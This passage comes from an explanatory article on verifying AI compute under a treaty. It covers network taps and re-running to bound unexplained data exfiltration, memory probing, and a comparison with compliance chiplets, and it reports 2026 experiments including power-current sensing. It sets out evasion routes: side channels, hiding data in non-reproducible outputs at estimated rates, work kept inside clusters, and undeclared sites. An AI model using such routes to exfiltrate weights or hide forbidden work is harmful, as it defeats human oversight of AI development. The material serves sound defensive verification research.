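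Radio signals or the power supply could also carry data past the taps. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep these hidden channels below a few kilobits a second, and doesn't try to block them completely. At one kilobit a second, copying out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years.

The model's own answers can leak much more data. If the re-run cannot reproduce them exactly, the operator can hide data in the differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still be hidden this way. With 200,000 accelerators each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out the same model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that every accelerator is fully occupied and that the operator controls every answer. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also measures how well a permitted calculation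 predicts the output, since better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

Cankaya and colleagues assume that each token leaves the data centre with about 200 bytes of packaging. In the same example, the traffic to be stored would come to roughly 6,900 terabytes a day, although most of it would be repetitive and easy to compress. They expect storage to cost a negligible fraction of what a data centre costs.

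#### Work that stays inside

Taps on the outer links do not record what the accelerators send one another. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their design only makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out, and does not directly prevent the work itself. This obstacle is useful if the result is a new model, but less so if the operator only needs a short answer to a question.

To monitor training, the verifier would need to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the much busier links inside it. The verifier could also test what is in the machines' memory by filling all the free memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces within a strict time limit. A server can read its own memory in about 100 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. If forbidden data had displaced some of the random data, the reply would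 be late or wrong. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that an outside probe can reliably distinguish one server's memory from another's.

The taps also reveal nothing about data centres unknown to the verifier. In the online discussion *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a reader objects that the scheme would at least need trustworthy tracking of chips. Cankaya agrees, but treats this as a separate, mainly political problem. The gap is serious, since Baker found that an early nuclear inspection system, which concentrated on declared sites, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

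### Taps compared with a compliance chiplet

| | Compliance chiplet in the package | Network taps and re-running |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Memory contents and instructions, if the accelerator's designer gives it access | Traffic entering and leaving a group of accelerators |
| Enforcement | Could block the accelerator | Cannot stop work inside the group |
| Delay to traffic | Depends on whether it can keep up with the memory | About 10–100 milliseconds |
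| When the verifier learns of a violation | At the next report | When it challenges the right record, perhaps much later |
| Chips both sides must trust | At least one for each accelerator | None, although both must accept the optical parts and physical security |
| Time to deploy | Years | Weeks or months is the goal, but nobody has shown it is possible |

Baker and colleagues agree that features inside the chip offer the most visibility and could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need at least 100,000 compliance chiplets. With network taps around groups of 250 accelerators, inspectors would have 400 boundaries to guard. Each boundary might have several taps, but they would be in known places outside the servers, where inspectors could replace them without destroying an accelerator.

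The main reason to prefer a chiplet is that it can enforce a limit, whereas taps can only show that an operator has broken one. An accelerator that needs a licence would stop when the licence ran out, even in a secret data centre. A verifier could use its network equipment to cut off a group of accelerators, but an operator willing to cheat openly could connect another cable. Cankaya designed the system only for covert adversaries.

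However, nobody has shown that a chiplet's defences could withstand an open attack by a state either. A device that can stop accelerators is also much harder for an operator to accept, as the dispute over Nvidia's H20 suggests. If the parties only want to know whether everyone is complying, they do not need the ability to stop accelerators. Nuclear inspectors cannot disable a warhead, and other states decide how to respond to their reports.

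The two approaches could also be combined. Baker and colleagues treat chip features, taps and analogue sensors as separate layers that could back each other up. With taps already in place, the parties might accept a less secure chiplet, because a false report would also have to match the recorded traffic.

### Experiments in 2026

The experiments published in 2026 tested individual parts of such a system. Cankaya and colleagues simulated their network device in software at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times too slow for a single 100-gigabit link. Speed is probably not the hardest problem, since other researchers had already built equipment that removes hidden messages from packets at 100 gigabits a second. But that equipment used a reprogrammed commercial switch, and Cankaya thinks a treaty would need purpose-made circuits that are harder to compromise.

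The engineering company Amodo Design has run early tests of memory wiping and is studying whether splitters work reliably on the fastest links. It also supplied the sensors for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200. The recordings include training runs hidden among declared work for customers. Such sensors could help detect forbidden work that the taps miss, because that work uses electricity even if its results never leave the building. But the test used one type of accelerator and known workloads, and an operator could try to disguise the power use of a real cluster.

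Cankaya and colleagues say their full design still needs to be tested on real hardware and then attacked by security specialists. They estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It could use just one AI server, one network device and one server to check the results.
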